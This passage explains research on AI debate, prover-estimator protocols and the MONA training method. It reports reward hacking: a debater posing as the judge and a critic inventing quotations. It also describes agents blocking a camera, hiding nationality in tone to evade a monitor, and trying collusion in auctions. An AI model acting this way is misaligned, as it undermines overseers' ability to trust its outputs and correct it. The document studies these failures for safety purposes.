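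Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version with language models in *From Competition to Coordination*. One copy of a model made a claim and gave it a probability, and another copy argued for changing that probability. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. Compared with the models' first answers, the Qwen family's average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on five tests of facts, common sense and ethics. The GPT and Llama families gained up to 5 points on four of the tests and lost about 1 point on the fifth. Llama's largest average gain, on a test of common misconceptions, came mostly from one model that gained 17 points.

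These experiments show that a second round of argument can improve an answer, but they provide little evidence about Hubinger's payments. Gho and colleagues prompted the models without training them on any reward, and assumed that both copies argued in good faith.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend the idea from yes-or-no questions to decisions in general. Several copies of a model add information in turn, and the mechanism records what the judge would decide after each contribution. At the end, the judge uses everything known to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision, and that estimate is the contribution's reward. In the debate example, with the logarithmic score and a final belief of 0.3, the misleading claim gets −0.95 and the reply gets +1.03.

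The number of contributors has to stay open, because a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also give a case in which the mechanism suppresses the truth. Correct information has a misleading refutation that is easy to provide, while the evidence that would defeat the refutation is hard to provide. A copy that expects the refutation withholds the correct information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have not yet trained a model with these rewards.

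### Estimated probabilities in debate

In a recursive debate, one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to dispute. The method fails if the first side can hide an error where neither side can find it. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime, but finding its factors may take an impractical amount of computation. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. The opponent knows one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

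Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by giving the two agents different jobs. A prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

Suppose there are four subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither agent knows which. The estimator can give each one a probability of 0.75 while stating that one of the four must be false, so the original claim fails. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 0.75 is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 one time in four, for an average of zero. The estimator only has to express its uncertainty well enough that the prover can't expect to gain by correcting it, and it can do this without finding the error.

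The rules calculate a reward for the prover in every round:

reward = w · c · (z − p)

Here p is the probability that the estimator gave the current claim in the previous round. The prover's call c is +1 if the prover says p was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The value z is 1 if answers to the new subclaims, sampled from the estimator's latest probabilities, support the current claim, and 0 if they don't. In the last round, z comes from human judgement instead. The weight w grows each round. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

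If the estimator first gave a claim a probability of 0.9 and its later probabilities imply only 0.6, a prover that said 0.9 was too high earns 0.3w on average. This reward depends on a change in the estimator's stated beliefs, and the prover has to predict the direction of that change, not just cause it.

The rules add up the rewards from all the rounds and give the total at the end. An honest prover may lose reward in the early rounds and recover it only when the estimator contradicts itself or is compared with the human judgement. The growing weights make that later gain larger than all the earlier losses, but an agent trained on each round's reward separately would have no reason to accept those losses.

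The proof that honesty can win requires a condition called stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. An argument in which all 50 steps must hold has a ρ of 50, because one error at a random step gives each step only a 2% chance of being wrong but always makes the conclusion wrong. If two thirds of a set of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of only 4, however many studies there are.

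Stability lets an honest prover win. Without it, a dishonest estimator could shift every probability slightly and greatly change the conclusion, while incurring only a small penalty for any one inconsistency. Protection against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability, since an honest estimator can still avoid losing, on average, to false arguments. However, the protocol also rejects true arguments that the prover can present only in an unstable form.

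With stability, an honest prover's average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d measures the depth of the argument. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, this lower bound is 1/256, so training may need many debates to detect the difference. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error that an earlier definition of stability caused in the main theorem. The guarantee applies to average payoffs over many questions, not to every verdict, and it assumes that the estimator can adapt to whatever strategy the prover has settled on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

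### Training debaters on the final verdict

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler form of debate. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's judgement supplies the reward.) Alice writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob writes a critique. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class is trained in both roles. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed throughout training.

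There are no step scores. After the last speech, the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. In a longer version Alice also writes a rebuttal, which receives the same reward as the solution. The problems have known answers, but the main experiments used them only to measure accuracy:

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
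|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers, no judge | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The gain at peak accuracy was only about 2 points, and the larger benefit came afterwards. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice had learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training these appeared about 90% of the time. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. This is valuable on tasks without known answers, where a developer can't tell when to stop training.

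Bob was less honest than these results might suggest. In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because Bob was still rewarded for every vote against Alice. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, Bob often invented quotations or accused Alice of misreading the problem.

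Bob's bluffs are to be expected, since he speaks last and nobody answers him. Adding a rebuttal from Alice raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge had reached without one. Early trials with the normal judge showed no benefit from the rebuttal.

Debate also needed more training. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, and Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable. A fixed critic that did not learn alongside Alice worked no better than no critic.

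The study supports adding a critic to a judge, but it doesn't compare rewards based on the verdict with rewards for each speech. It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond mathematics. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

### Keeping outcomes out of the score

Verdict payments make each agent care about what happens after its own turn. That is useful when a reply exposes a bad claim, but it also gives an agent a reason to spend early steps preparing a later exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that reason. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise

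reward now + expected later rewards

whereas MONA maximises

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast, made without seeing what the action leads to, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Training never passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to help.

The strongest argument for this method is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money that starts sending malicious software by email. A scanner would catch the code at first. If training penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer sees a use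 for it. This holds even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

The agent can do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of continuing with some expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert. If the approval equals the value of continuing with the best policy, the agent's policy is optimal.

The first test of MONA used programming problems. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the ten tests that it passed, and the test score had a tenth of that reward's weight.

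In an invented case, thorough and trivial tests both get the full quality score, but the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | What ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary reinforcement learning led the agent to write tests that were correct but too simple. This agent earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same scores. The model already programmed well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. This instruction may have affected what it learned.

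The camera experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole added 1 to the agent's reward, and each step subtracted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going into the hole. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended route hypothetically takes 10 steps and the exploit takes 30, the total rewards are 0.9 and 1.7.

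An agent that optimised one step at a time, with approval based on the intended behaviour, pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task, but even with large errors, some planning length gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

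### When approval depends on results

A third experiment shows how easily outcomes can become part of the score again. An agent rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to accept them. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

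Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent encoded the applicant's nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor detected almost none of this. Under MONA, the agent scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then calculated approval differently. They gave the rewritten application to a frozen model, let it decide, and used the result as the approval for the rewriting. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the frozen model responded to that tone. Training only one step at a time did not prevent this, because the approval was now based on the outcome.

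The frozen model was in effect a second agent, so the result suggests a risk for teams of agents. If the approval a proposer receives depends on how well the checker does with the proposer's draft, the proposer can learn to exploit the checker, even though neither is trained on its own later rewards.

Approval can fall anywhere between a pure forecast and the real result. The overseer could predict how useful a step will be (the approach the main experiments imitated), ask better-informed forecasters, or run a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues expect approval that depends more on outcomes to bring higher measured rewards but less safety. They warn that even a prediction market could cause problems in the loan task, since traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning the reason. The same could happen with Hubinger's predictor if the judge's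 final belief rewarded the exploit. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines how MONA's protection weakens as approval depends more on outcomes.

There is little direct evidence about several agents learning together. In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to keep them competing. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways to collude, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but they always went back to competing, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

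The method has other limits:

- It does nothing about exploits that fit into one step. An agent can still flatter the overseer, or write code that simply lists the expected test outputs. In the debate example, a judge who is fooled by the misleading claim would approve of it under MONA too.
- The overseer has to be able to judge each step, so steps must be small enough to evaluate. For very capable agents, that may be a severe restriction.
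- The agent will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's famous 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.
- MONA removes one incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since an agent may have learned to pursue exploits in some other way.

Farquhar and colleagues don't generally recommend MONA for today's systems, because the harm these systems can do is still limited and developers can probably detect and fix their exploits in time. They advise developers to improve monitoring first, except when even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

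### Forecasts or real results

The advice to keep outcomes out of step scores conflicts with much of the earlier evidence. Learned scorers often failed when they weren't tied to real results, and mixing in verified answers kept several training runs from collapsing. In another approach, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Liang and colleagues (2025), the overseer sees a simulation of an action's consequences before rating it. This is meant to reduce flattery, because advice that sounds pleasant may turn out badly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that flattery is a problem but prefer to address it by improving oversight of single steps, since outcome-based feedback can reward multi-step exploits.

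Whether to tie step scores to final results depends mainly on whether the agents can influence the final check. If outsiders write the tests and the agents can't see or change them, wrong step scores are the greater danger, and real results are the best way to correct them. If the agents help produce the evidence for the final check, a good result may only show that they made the check easier to pass. Tying step scores to that result would then teach the scorer to value the steps that made it easier.

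A check can also miss something important even when the agents can't influence it. The loan agent couldn't alter the correct decisions in the data, but matching them meant using nationality, which the designers wanted to rule out. More accurate step scores trained on those decisions would have made the problem worse.

One task can call for both approaches. Suppose the checker writes the tests and the proposer then writes the code. An overseer can score the tests for correctness and coverage without seeing how the code does on them, and that score should be the checker's whole reward for the step. The proposer's reward can come from a separate set of tests that neither agent has seen. If the designer also rewards the checker for the proposer's result, the checker has a reason to write tests that steer the proposer towards whatever the separate set rewards. This is risky unless the separate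 tests cover everything that matters.
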